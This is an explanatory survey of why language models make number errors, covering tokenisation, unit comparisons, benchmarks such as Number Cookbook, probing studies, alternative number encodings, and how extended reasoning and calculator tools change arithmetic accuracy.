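### Is 9.11 larger than 9.9?

The best-known number error of 2024 was the answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* attributes the error to the tokeniser, which often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". A model that compares the last tokens will pick 9.11, because 11 is larger than 9. This can't explain the error in a model that reads one digit at a time, because the first digit after the point is 1 in 9.11 and 9 in 9.9.

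Another explanation is that 9.11 often comes after 9.9 in text, for example in software versions and numbered sections. The research organisation Transluce found evidence for something like this in 2024. When Llama 3.1 8B compared 9.8 with 9.11, units tied to dates and Bible verses were active, and switching such units off helped the model to answer correctly. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, so on this account the model used an order that works in other settings but not for decimals.

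*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) also used interventions to study the error in Llama 3.1 8B. It tested the hypothesis that the error depends on the question's format by comparing the plain question with one that began with "Q:". If this small change affects whether the model makes the error, the representation of 9.11 can't be the only cause, since the number is the same in both questions.

Leading models have largely stopped making this kind of mistake. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested eight leading models on numbers with up to 15 significant digits, including decimals. Almost all were perfect at finding the largest or smallest number in a list, sorting a list and choosing the interval that contains a number.

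### 110 centimetres or 1.2 metres

Smaller models still have trouble when the numerals come with units. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. They measured how close each comparison was with this margin:

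margin = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂

Here r₁ and r₂ are the numerals, and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of the units. With base-10 logarithms and sizes in metres, the margin for 110 cm and 1.2 m is 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0, or about −0.04. It is negative because the second length is larger, and near zero because the two lengths are almost equal.

The models were accurate when the margin was large and much less accurate when it was near zero. A noisy number line would produce the same pattern, so Sasaki and colleagues looked at which answer the models preferred and fitted formulas to predict the strength of that preference from different kinds of information. The table gives R² for Qwen3 4B on metric lengths. In "close pairs", one length is at most about 1.6 times the other.

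| Information in the formula | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The true margin | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Which numeral is larger and which unit is larger | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The true margin hardly varies among close pairs, so it couldn't have explained much in those pairs. But two simple cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained most of the model's preferences. These cues always conflict in close pairs with different metric units. For example, 110 cm has the larger number, but 1.2 m has the larger unit. The model seems to weigh one cue against the other instead of converting both lengths to the same unit.

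Sasaki and colleagues also changed the hidden states along directions that tracked the difference between the numerals or between the units, and the model's answers shifted as expected. This is good evidence that the errors come from something the model represents. However, the model could represent 110 and 1.2 accurately and still make these errors, because the problem is how it combines numerals with units.

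### Errors by task and length

Questions about one kind of mistake don't show how common number errors are. *Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a broader benchmark based on the Chinese school curriculum. It has 17 tasks, such as adding, finding the larger number and picking out a particular digit. The numbers appear as integers, decimals, fractions or scientific notation, which makes 41 workable combinations of task and format. Models had to answer without tools or written working.

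Yang and colleagues divided the questions into four bands by number of digits. The bands ran from 1–4 digits to 15–20 for the harder tasks, and from 1–10 digits to 61–100 for the easier ones.

| Task and model | Shortest | Second | Third | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding integers, GPT-4o | nearly 100% | 80% | 40% | 15% |
| Adding decimals, GPT-4o | 90% | 60% | 15% | under 5% |
| Counting the digits in an integer, Qwen2 | nearly 100% | 50% | under 5% | under 5% |

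Even for the shortest numbers, the best models averaged less than 20% accuracy with fractions and scientific notation. GPT-4o correctly named a given digit of the longest integers only 20% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

Models were better at finding the larger of two integers in the "hard" version of the task, where the numbers had the same length and began with the same digits, than in the ordinary version, where the numbers often had different lengths and one could be thousands of times larger. This is the opposite of what a number line predicts. Yang and colleagues suggest that models compare numbers digit by digit, which is easier when the digits line up. This agrees with Levy and Geva's observation that models' errors are often spread across the digits of an answer rather than clustered around its value.

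Some of these errors disappeared without any change to the tokeniser. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B further on their tasks, and after only 800 steps it matched or beat GPT-4o on several of them, including adding decimals and finding the larger number. They conclude that for many tasks the main problem is too little variety in the training data. The extra training helped much less with tasks about individual digits, where the tokeniser is a more likely cause.

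*Numeracy in Large Language Models* repeated the benchmark in 2026 with newer models. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning answered 77% to 93% of the questions correctly when the numbers were of ordinary length. With longer numbers, their scores were 29 to 36 percentage points lower.

Even small models now do short sums almost perfectly. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports scores of 98.5% to 100% on simple addition and subtraction for four open models, one that reads single digits and three that have tokens for longer numerals. Leading models also did very well at addition in Kreitner's tests, but without extended reasoning, none scored above 60% on multiplication or division. The score is roughly the share of significant digits a model gets right before its first mistake.

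The best models are almost perfect at comparison, which depends on magnitude, and much weaker at multiplication, where every digit has to be right. If weak representation causes their remaining errors, the weakness is more likely to be in how they represent exact digits than in a human-like sense of size.

### Correct inside, wrong in the answer

A model can also give a wrong answer even when its hidden states contain the information needed for the right one. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models to compare numbers written in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were right only 50% to 70% of the time. Linear probes recovered the correct answer from the same models' hidden states with 94% to 99% accuracy.

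Some of the failures had little to do with numbers. Llama 2 and Mistral nearly always chose the second number, apparently because they copied the pattern of the single example in the prompt. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, was right 94% of the time, but Yuchi and colleagues couldn't inspect its hidden states.

To test whether better representations would lead to better answers, the researchers trained the open models on these comparisons in two ways. The first was ordinary training on the text of the answers. The second combined this with training the models so that a probe on one late layer could identify the larger number.

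| Model | Before training | Ordinary training | With the probe's goal added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven | 57.3% | 91.6% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 64.2% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% | 96.4% | 95.8% |

Ordinary training removed about four fifths of the errors. Adding the probe's training objective removed more than a third of the rest, though it made Llama 3.1 slightly worse. Yuchi and colleagues take the extra gain as a sign that better representations cause better answers, but the probe was trained to answer the same question as the model, so the models may simply have benefited from extra practice at comparing. In a cleaner test, the researchers trained the hidden states to encode each number's magnitude more precisely and found no improvement.

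In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) used a probe designed for periodic features to look for correct results inside models doing arithmetic. When one model got a multiplication wrong, the probe found the right result in at least one layer 26% of the time. For division, the figure was 94%. This is a lenient test, because a success in any layer counts, and a probe trained on correct results might do part of the calculation itself.

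They then pushed the hidden states towards the pattern for the correct result. Depending on the model and layer, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. But the researchers had to supply the correct result to know where to push. The experiment shows that these patterns influence the answer, but not that the model would have found the correct result if it had represented the numbers in the question more cleanly.

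A similar edit can fail when it treats a number as a position on a line. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024), researchers shifted the hidden states by exactly the amount that should have changed one value into another, but the model still predicted the original value. Larger shifts in early layers ruined the answer, and shifts in late layers had no effect.

### Tracing errors to layers

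*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) looked for where wrong answers arise in three models as they counted repeated items in a list. In each model, a single MLP 85% to 93% of the way through the layers produced the wrong answer. In Llama 3.2 1B, the MLP in layer 14 produced "8" however long the list was. In a larger model, removing the responsible MLP's output shifted the model's scores towards the correct count for every length tested, though not always enough to change the answer.

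This result is clear causal evidence against the view that weak representation causes the error. The model had represented the count correctly, but a later component overwrote it in response to the format of the question.

Most errors probably don't have such a simple source. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studied plus and minus sign errors in math problems such as calculating determinants. The most influential attention head had less than 7% of the combined effect of the MLPs, and switching it off corrected no answers. In a Qwen model, switching off all attention in the layer most closely linked to the error corrected none of 191 wrong answers.

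Models can also fail to detect an error they have already written. *The Validation Gap* (2025) found attention heads that check whether the numbers in a worked solution match. If a solution gets a sum wrong and repeats the wrong result in its conclusion, the two numbers match, so these heads do not detect the error. Here too, a model can fail even if it represents both numbers accurately.

### Regrouping the digits

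The tests above changed a model's hidden states or its training. A simpler test is to change only how the tokeniser divides a number. Singh and Strouse did this by adding commas, which make GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 group digits from the right instead of the left.

| | Without commas | With commas |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 · 302 · 080 |
| Second number | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 · 529 · 456 |
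| Sum | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 · 831 · 536 |
| GPT-3.5's accuracy on 90 such sums | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4's accuracy on 90 such sums | 84.4% | 98.9% |

With commas, the last group of the answer depends only on the last groups of the two numbers. Without commas, the groups in this example don't line up, because the answer has eight digits and the numbers being added have seven. For instance, the group 315 depends on digits from both 830 and 208.

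This misalignment accounts for most of GPT-3.5's errors. When the answer was longer than both numbers, the model got 8% of the sums right without commas. Apart from a few answers of the wrong length, every wrong answer had the first three digits right and the fourth digit wrong. The fourth digit is the first in the answer's second token. In the example above, the largest possible mistake in that digit would change the sum by about 0.5%, so the model estimated the size of the answer well. The number of carries made no clear difference to accuracy.

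Singh and Strouse tested other explanations for why commas helped. Dollar signs and hash signs in the same places worked almost as well, so the familiarity of commas explains little of the improvement. Adding tokens gives the model more steps in which to compute, but extra spaces didn't help, and neither did separators that kept the original grouping. The direction of grouping therefore caused many of these errors.

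The effect varies between models. It was smaller in a later version of GPT-4 but grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume is a smaller model. In *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026), correctly placed commas made some models slightly better at arithmetic, while other number formats generally made them worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly with all kinds of formatted numbers. It splits numerals into single digits, so it has no misaligned groups for commas to fix.

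### Does the tokeniser change the input or the task?

A tokeniser determines both how a model reads numbers and how it has to write them. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) argue in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* that the effect on writing matters more. A model that writes 578 as a single token has to work out all three digits of 347 + 231 at once. If it gets one digit wrong, the training loss doesn't reflect that the other two were right. A model that writes one digit at a time can work the digits out in turn and gets a separate training signal for each.

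Baeumel and colleagues separated the two effects by training small transformers on three-digit sums with every combination of input and output. The digits were in reverse order, so that a model writing one digit at a time could start with the units. The table shows the average accuracy of the five best checkpoints of each kind.

| Numbers in the question | Answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 100% |
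| Whole numbers | Single digits | 98.6% |
| Single digits | Whole number | 98.9% |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 85.3% |

Baeumel and colleagues found that, across all their training runs, networks that wrote answers in the same way learned at a similar pace, however they read the question. They conclude that the output causes the difference in performance. But among the best checkpoints of networks that had to write whole numbers, those that read single digits got 98.9% right and those that read whole numbers got 85.3%. The input therefore seems to matter when the output is difficult.

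The output format also affected what the networks represented. Just before the answer, probes could decode all three digits of the sum if the network had to write it as one token, but only the first digit to be written if the network wrote one digit per token. This fits the finding by Fu and colleagues that networks learned periodic features from addition only when the numbers took up several tokens.

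This complicates comparisons between models with different tokenisers, because a difference in errors could come from the task each model learned rather than from how it represents the numbers it reads. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on number reasoning and found that 69% made such comparisons without mentioning the tokenisers.

This objection applies less to the comma experiment, which tested the same trained model on the same sums. Singh and Strouse also asked GPT-3.5 to answer with commas when the question had none. This helped less than having the model first repeat the question with commas, so the form of the input also mattered in that model.

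Developers have to choose a tokeniser before they train a model. Yang and colleagues trained models with 0.1 to 3 billion parameters from scratch, and those with single-digit tokens did at least as well as those with two- or three-digit tokens. When the researchers changed the tokeniser of Llama 3.1 8B after training, its performance fell, and further training on number tasks didn't bring it back to its original level.

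### One vector for each number

Some researchers represent each number as a single token instead of a series of digits, and compute the token's vector from the number's value. Such encodings include xVal, FoNE and BitTokens.

**xVal** represents every number with the same learned vector multiplied by the number's value, so the vector for 3 is three times as long as the vector for 1. *xVal* (2023) tested the method on global temperatures and simulated planetary orbits, where small changes in value should have small effects. But transformers rescale their vectors inside each layer, which can erase information held in a vector's length. To limit this, the values have to lie between −5 and 5, which leaves little room for precise or very large numbers.

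FoNE stores a number as positions on dials, much like the periodic features that models learn on their own, and uses a sine and a cosine for each digit. *Neural Isomorphic Fields* (2026) explains that a vector with d entries can therefore hold at most d/2 digits. Dials make addition easy because nothing has to be carried, but Kreitner and colleagues proved that to multiply 12 by 13, a network has to recover the digits from the dials, multiply each pair, carry, and then convert the result back into dial positions.

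**BitTokens**, by Kreitner and colleagues, uses the binary format in which computers store decimals. For example, this format stores 6.5 as 1.625 × 2². It has one bit for the sign, 11 for the exponent (here 2) and 52 for the fraction (here 0.625). Each bit becomes a separate entry in the vector, equal to −1 or 1. The vector also contains the bits of the reciprocal (here 1/6.5), which makes division easier to learn. When the model writes a number, a separate component predicts all 64 bits at once.

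Kreitner and colleagues compared these encodings with ordinary digit tokens in small GPT-2-style models, which they trained from scratch on text and 30 million examples of each number task.

| Encoding | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| xVal | Poor on all tasks | Limited range and precision |
| FoNE | Learned addition but struggled with multiplication and division | Multiplication requires decoding the digits first |
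| BitTokens | Nearly perfect at comparison and the four basic operations | Must compute the whole result in one step |

BitTokens did not make the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. BitTokens did better than xVal and FoNE on multi-step calculations. But all the encodings did badly at powers and standard deviations, and models with ordinary digit tokens were better at finding the mean of a list. Writing an answer digit by digit gives a model several steps to work it out.

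These experiments are the strongest evidence that the way a model represents numbers can cause errors, because Kreitner and colleagues compared the encodings in similar models on the same tasks. Baeumel's objection still applies, because each encoding also changed how the model wrote its answers and how the training loss scored them.

The results also show that a representation can be good without being human-like. Kreitner and colleagues put numbers on a logarithmic scale to fit very small and very large ones into xVal's range. This made xVal's representation close to the mental number line, but it performed worst. BitTokens performed best, although its loss isn't always lower for closer answers. If the correct answer is 7, or 0111 in binary, then 8 (1000) is closer than 3 (0011), but the loss is higher for 8 because it has four wrong bits and 3 has only one.

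An encoding based only on value would also lose distinctions that matter in text. It would give 7 and 007 the same vector, and also 2.5 and 2.50, although 2.50 implies a more precise measurement. Kreitner and colleagues acknowledge that a full-sized model would need reliable ways to find numbers in text and preserve their format. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* estimates that switching an existing model to xVal, one such encoding, would cost about as much as training the model again.

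### From bare sums to prose

It is not yet clear whether better arithmetic would make models more reliable with numbers in prose. Kreitner and colleagues tested BitTokens only on bare calculations, and they list word problems among the open questions. The tests of xVal used tables of scientific data.

Comparisons between models suggest that handling bare numbers and solving word problems are partly separate abilities. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* tested the same models on bare number tasks and on problems written in prose. One of the prose tests, GSM-Symbolic, uses school word problems with the numbers changed.

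| Test | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare number tasks, ordinary lengths | 76.6% | 82.2% | 92.5% |
| Arithmetic within a text | 84.8% | 73.2% | 77.2% |
| Word problems | 96.8% | 75.7% | 26.4% |
| Word problems with an added clause | 94.3% | 85.5% | 10.5% |

Gemini was the best at bare number tasks and by far the worst at word problems, while GPT-5.4 was the reverse. Some of these scores are hard to believe as measures of ability. According to the same survey, leading models solve more than 95% of the original school problems, so 26% is strikingly low, and an added clause should not make the problems easier for Claude. The format of the answers may have affected the scores. The table is therefore better evidence that results on bare numbers don't automatically transfer to word problems than of how well each model solves word problems.

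Numbers in ordinary text also seem harder to read from a model's hidden states. In Mistral 7B, Yuchi and colleagues recovered values with a typical error of 2.3% when the numbers appeared in a fixed question, but 19% in scientific papers. Štefánik and colleagues found that probes trained on artificial sums worked poorly on natural text, while probes trained on natural text worked on both. The difficulty may reflect a weakness of the probes, since a number in a paper can be a measurement, a date or a reference to a section.

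To test whether a better encoding helps with word problems, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one with digit tokens and one with BitTokens, and give both the same calculations as bare arithmetic and as word problems. They would also have to record which numbers each model took from the word problem and what it did with them. A better encoding could help a model that correctly decides to multiply 48 by 37 but gets the product wrong, but it wouldn't correct the answer of a model that multiplies the wrong two numbers.

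## The view that reasoning and tools make the difference unimportant

Most people can't multiply 983 by 43 in their heads. They may use their sense of quantity to estimate an answer of around 40,000, but they use pen and paper or a calculator to get the exact one. A language model can likewise write out the steps before it answers, which developers call extended reasoning, or write code for an ordinary program to run. For calculations that have to be right, *Numeracy in Large Language Models* describes an emerging consensus in favour of code. If either method works, it may hardly matter whether the model's internal representation of 983 resembles the brain's.

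### One multiplication, three ways

Multiplying 983 by 43 takes six single-digit products, which fall into four columns:

| Column | Products | Sum | With the carry | Written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 3 × 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Tens | 8 × 3 + 3 × 4 | 36 | 36 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 9 × 3 + 8 × 4 | 59 | 62 | 2 |
| Thousands | 9 × 4 | 36 | 42 | 42 |

The answer is 42,269. A model that answers directly has to write the 4 first, although carrying starts from the right, and it has only one pass through its layers to work out each token. A rough estimate helps with the first digits, since an estimate within 1% puts the answer between about 41,850 and 42,690. A memorised table of one-digit products gives the final 9. The 2 and the 6 in the middle depend on the column sums and the carries, so neither the estimate nor the table gives them.

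Small models' mistakes fit this description fairly well. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five of them on nearly 17,000 multiplications. Gemma 4 E2B got 40% right with two-digit numbers and 2.6% with three-digit numbers. When Qwen3.5-2B was wrong, it was off by only 1.1% on average. When its tens digit was wrong, it still matched the correct digit in being odd or even 93% of the time, compared with 44% by chance. If the correct tens digit were even, for example, the model would be more likely to answer 42,249 than 42,259. This would fit a model that tracked odd and even more reliably than exact digits. But the Llama and Gemma models showed no such pattern, so it may be peculiar to the Qwen family.

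Larger models make similar mistakes, but on larger numbers. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, asked GPT-5.2 for only the answer and found that it could multiply any two numbers up to 126. For 127 × 82 it gave 10,314 instead of 10,414. Its answer was within 1% of the correct one, and the last two digits were right.

Writing out the steps makes the task much easier. The model can split the numbers into (900 + 80 + 3) × (40 + 3), write down the six products, and keep a running total: 36,000, then 38,700, 41,900, 42,140, 42,260 and 42,269. Each step needs a fact from the times tables, the right number of zeros or the sum of two numbers. The text stores the intermediate results, so the model doesn't have to keep them in its hidden states.

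Each written step still has to be small enough for the model to carry out. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer network with about 10.6 million parameters that learned to write out the steps of multi-digit multiplication. It got the single-digit products and the zeros right, and it could add two numbers almost perfectly. But the format required it to add up to nine terms at once, and it scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication.

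When the model can run code, it only has to write "983*43". It must copy five digits and choose the right operation, but it doesn't have to estimate how large the answer is.

### What extended reasoning adds

Kreitner and colleagues measured how much written steps help. They tested leading models from 2025 at their highest and lowest reasoning settings, on numbers with up to 15 significant digits, and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

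| Model and reasoning | Addition | Multiplication | Division | Standard deviation | Tokens per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 76.6% | 14.2% | 6.6% | 3.8% | 21 |
| GPT-5, maximal | 98.4% | 97.8% | 91.4% | 34.4% | 8,749 |
| DeepSeek v3.1, none | 74.6% | 20.2% | 16.4% | 3.4% | 12 |
| DeepSeek v3.1, maximal | 92.4% | 63.6% | 54.0% | 11.0% | 6,921 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, minimal | 82.2% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 4.4% | 101 |
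| Gemini 2.5 Pro, maximal | 91.0% | 42.2% | 48.0% | 8.8% | 11,901 |

The researchers told the models not to use a calculator but couldn't check whether GPT-5 and Gemini complied, so those scores are upper limits on what the two models can do without one. Even so, GPT-5's accuracy on multiplication rose from about 14% to about 98%.

Kreitner and colleagues regard both reasoning and tools as crutches, partly because of the computation they require. At GPT-5's rate, 100 multiplications would take about 875,000 tokens. Using more tokens doesn't guarantee a better answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro used more than GPT-5 but got fewer than half of its multiplications right. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Gemini used 21.3 times as many tokens on its high setting as on its minimal one, but did worse on some tasks.

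Reasoning also seems to change the kind of error a model makes, which is better support for this view than the higher scores. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested how well models count items in long texts. For answers without reasoning, it used a formula from research on human number sense, in which the model makes one noisy estimate and the noise grows in proportion to the count. For answers with reasoning, it assumed a series of steps, each with a small chance of failure. The two formulas predict very different declines, as these invented error rates show:

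| Items | One estimate, with noise of 5% of the count | Separate steps, each failing 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 68% | 90% |
| 20 | 38% | 82% |
| 40 | 20% | 67% |

On counts the researchers had held back, the step formula explained 92% of the variation in accuracy with reasoning. The noise formula explained 83% of the variation without reasoning, though its predictions were typically off by about 15 percentage points. So a model behaves a little like someone estimating the size of a crowd when it answers at once, but with reasoning it behaves like someone counting the people and occasionally losing count.

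But a model that writes out its steps still depends on how it represents numbers. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight reasoning models arithmetic problems in base 10 and base 7, with one to ten digits and 32 attempts at each problem. At least one attempt was correct for every base 10 addition problem, but for an average of 40% of the base 7 multiplication problems, none was. The written method is the same in both bases, but the products of digits are written differently. In base 7, the product of 5 and 5 is written 34, because 25 is three sevens and four.

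The models may not know the base 7 tables. They may also lack a suitable way to represent the numbers, since the periodic features that researchers have found in models mostly repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Most people would struggle with base 7 too, so this result doesn't show a difference between models and people. It does show that a procedure is reliable only if the facts it uses are correct.

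### Long sums, with and without code

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested models on adding numbers of every length from 1 to 100 digits, with 100 sums at each length, and asked for just the answer. All six models tested without running code, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, fell well below 100% accuracy as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code. Its remaining errors occurred when it didn't use the tool or copied the tool's answer incorrectly.

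Without code, two kinds of mistake accounted for 63% of GPT-5's errors, 88% of Claude's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In the first, the model misaligns the numbers. It might add 555,555 to 123,456 as if the first number had an extra zero at the end, and so begin its answer with 5679 instead of 6790. In the second, it carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10.

The carrying mistakes look mostly like independent slips in a generally reliable procedure, and they have little to do with a blurred sense of size. A model with a 1% chance of a slip at each column that involves a carry will get through 15 such columns without a mistake 86% of the time.

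The alignment mistakes are more closely related to how models read numerals. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, so that its tokeniser could split them evenly into groups of three. But models that read each digit separately made more alignment mistakes overall, so a simpler tokeniser wouldn't necessarily fix them.

### The mathematics of 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems in mathematics and computer science. One was a faster way to multiply integers (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). In November, with help from Anthropic's models, Levent Alpöge proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for prime numbers. The proof came with 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson,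 2026).

The multiplication result shows how different this work is from doing sums. The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which takes n² products for two n-digit numbers. *What AI math is like* (Vitalik, 2026) explains the faster methods with 1234 × 5678. Adding the digit products in each column gives 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32, and carrying turns these into 7,006,652. The fast Fourier transform finds all the column sums in roughly n log n steps, without multiplying each pair of digits.

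OpenAI's algorithm speeds up the transform by splitting it into smaller ones and doing parts of them simultaneously. Aaronson gives the new running time as about n × (log n)^0.9999999999999. Even for a number with more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe, that exponent would save less than a trillionth of the work. The algorithm also has so much fixed overhead that it is useless at any practical size.

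A model can therefore discover a new way to multiply without being able to multiply reliably in one pass. The proof is about an arbitrary n, so the model never has to represent a particular 40-digit number. Human mathematics can be similar, since few of the advanced statements in Amalric and Dehaene's experiment involved numbers. Some research depends on particular cases. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, and finding a counterexample can involve calculation. But a high score in research mathematics is weak evidence of how well a model reads a table of figures.

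It is much stronger evidence that models can sustain long chains of reasoning, which this view depends on. If each line of a 17-million-line proof had even a one-in-a-million chance of an uncorrected error, the proof would almost certainly fail. A checker such as Lean catches these errors so the model can try again.

Mathematicians can also ignore failed attempts. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get the 372 results, and the other attempts did no harm. Someone who asks a model for a drug dose or a tax bill usually has no checker and needs the first answer to be right.

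### What a calculator can't correct

Suppose a prescription is for 0.5 milligrams per kilogram and the patient weighs 70 kilograms. The correct dose is 35 milligrams. If the model reads 0.5 as 5, the calculator will correctly multiply 5 by 70 and return 350 milligrams, which is ten times too much. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* makes the general point that tool use shifts the demands on the model but doesn't remove them.

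Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, compared how models performed when they had no calculator, when they had to use one, and when they could choose. They tested GPT-5.5 and six open models on bare multiplications, including squares of numbers with up to 40 digits, and on GSM-Hard, a set of school word problems with the original small numbers replaced by large ones. A word problem, unlike a bare multiplication, requires the model to work out what to calculate, and the calculator can't help with that. Across all their tasks, which also included web searches, they found that using a tool sometimes made no difference or made the answer worse.

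Models are also bad at predicting when they need a tool. Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers on the open models' hidden states to predict whether a model would fail without the tool. The classifiers were generally more accurate than the models' own assessments, which suggests that the hidden states contained information the models didn't fully use.

Some models don't use the tool at all. In *Doing Less with More* (2026), researchers instructed Phi4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, to use a tool for every operation, and it never called one. Sato points out that a model may not use a calculator for a small product, which would be reasonable for 7 × 8 but a mistake for 127 × 82.

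Larger models, too, can ignore a tool's result. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) gave AI agents a mathematical solver while they worked out joint plans from incomplete information. The solver helped in most scenarios, but when the agents had to divide up tasks, GPT-5.1 never adopted the solver's plan. It tended to do the calculation itself and could end up with a worse plan. Some weaker models misjudged the situation and gave the solver the wrong inputs, so the solver returned a wrong solution.

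Extended reasoning has a similar limit. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) tested questions about dates hundreds or thousands of days apart. Reasoning raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy to only about 50%, after which more reasoning didn't help. The questions require simple arithmetic but also correct handling of leap years, and a better representation of a number like 1,000 wouldn't help the model identify those years. The model could also confuse different calendars.

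These experiments show that such errors happen, in some cases with leading models. None of the experiments used medical records or company accounts, so they don't show how often the errors would occur in a hospital or a bank.

A sense of size could be more useful with a calculator than without one. A nurse who sees 350 milligrams where 35 would be normal may notice the mistake without doing the sum. Models' direct answers are often about the right size, so they may have the information to make the same check. It is less certain that they use it, because models can give a wrong answer even when a probe can read the right one from their hidden states.

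### Where the remaining errors come from

The disagreement is about why a model with reasoning and tools still gets quantities wrong. A better way of representing numbers won't help much if the model misreads a document, plans the wrong calculation or loses its place. But the representation still matters, even with a good calculator, if the model confuses 785 with 685 because it represents them similarly.

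Final scores can't settle this, but the expressions that models send to a calculator could. Suppose an invoice lists 785 items at 43 dollars each and mentions another 612 in a warehouse. The correct expression is 785 × 43, and each kind of mistake suggests a different cause:

| What the model does | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Sends 791 × 43 | Imprecise representation of size |
| Sends 685 × 43 | Confusion between similar numerals |
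| Sends 612 × 43 | Attention to the wrong part of the text |
| Sends 785 + 43 | Poor planning |
| Sends nothing, or ignores the result | Poor judgement about the tool |

A single mistake would prove little, since a model could write 685 instead of 785 through an ordinary copying error. Researchers would need thousands of documents and a control in which the model copies letter codes, such as "KRT", that have as many tokens as the numerals. If the model miscopied the codes just as often, the problem would be copying in general. If it made more mistakes with numerals, and the wrong numerals were unusually close to the right ones in value or spelling, the number representation would be the more likely cause. Researchers could then test this directly by replacing the hidden state for 785 with that of a number the model confuses less often and checking whether the errors disappear.

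The evidence so far suggests, though not decisively, that errors come from reading and procedure rather than from how models represent digits. Miscopied results, skipped tools and wrong inputs all fit that explanation. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) also supports it. The paper tested three versions of a model on written-out arithmetic. The models got 97% to 100% of the problems right when a carry ran through every digit, but only 66% to 74% when the digits suggested a long chain of carries that didn't occur. Random noise in the representation of digits should have made the real chains at least as hard. More probably, the models recognised a familiar pattern and followed it where it didn't apply.
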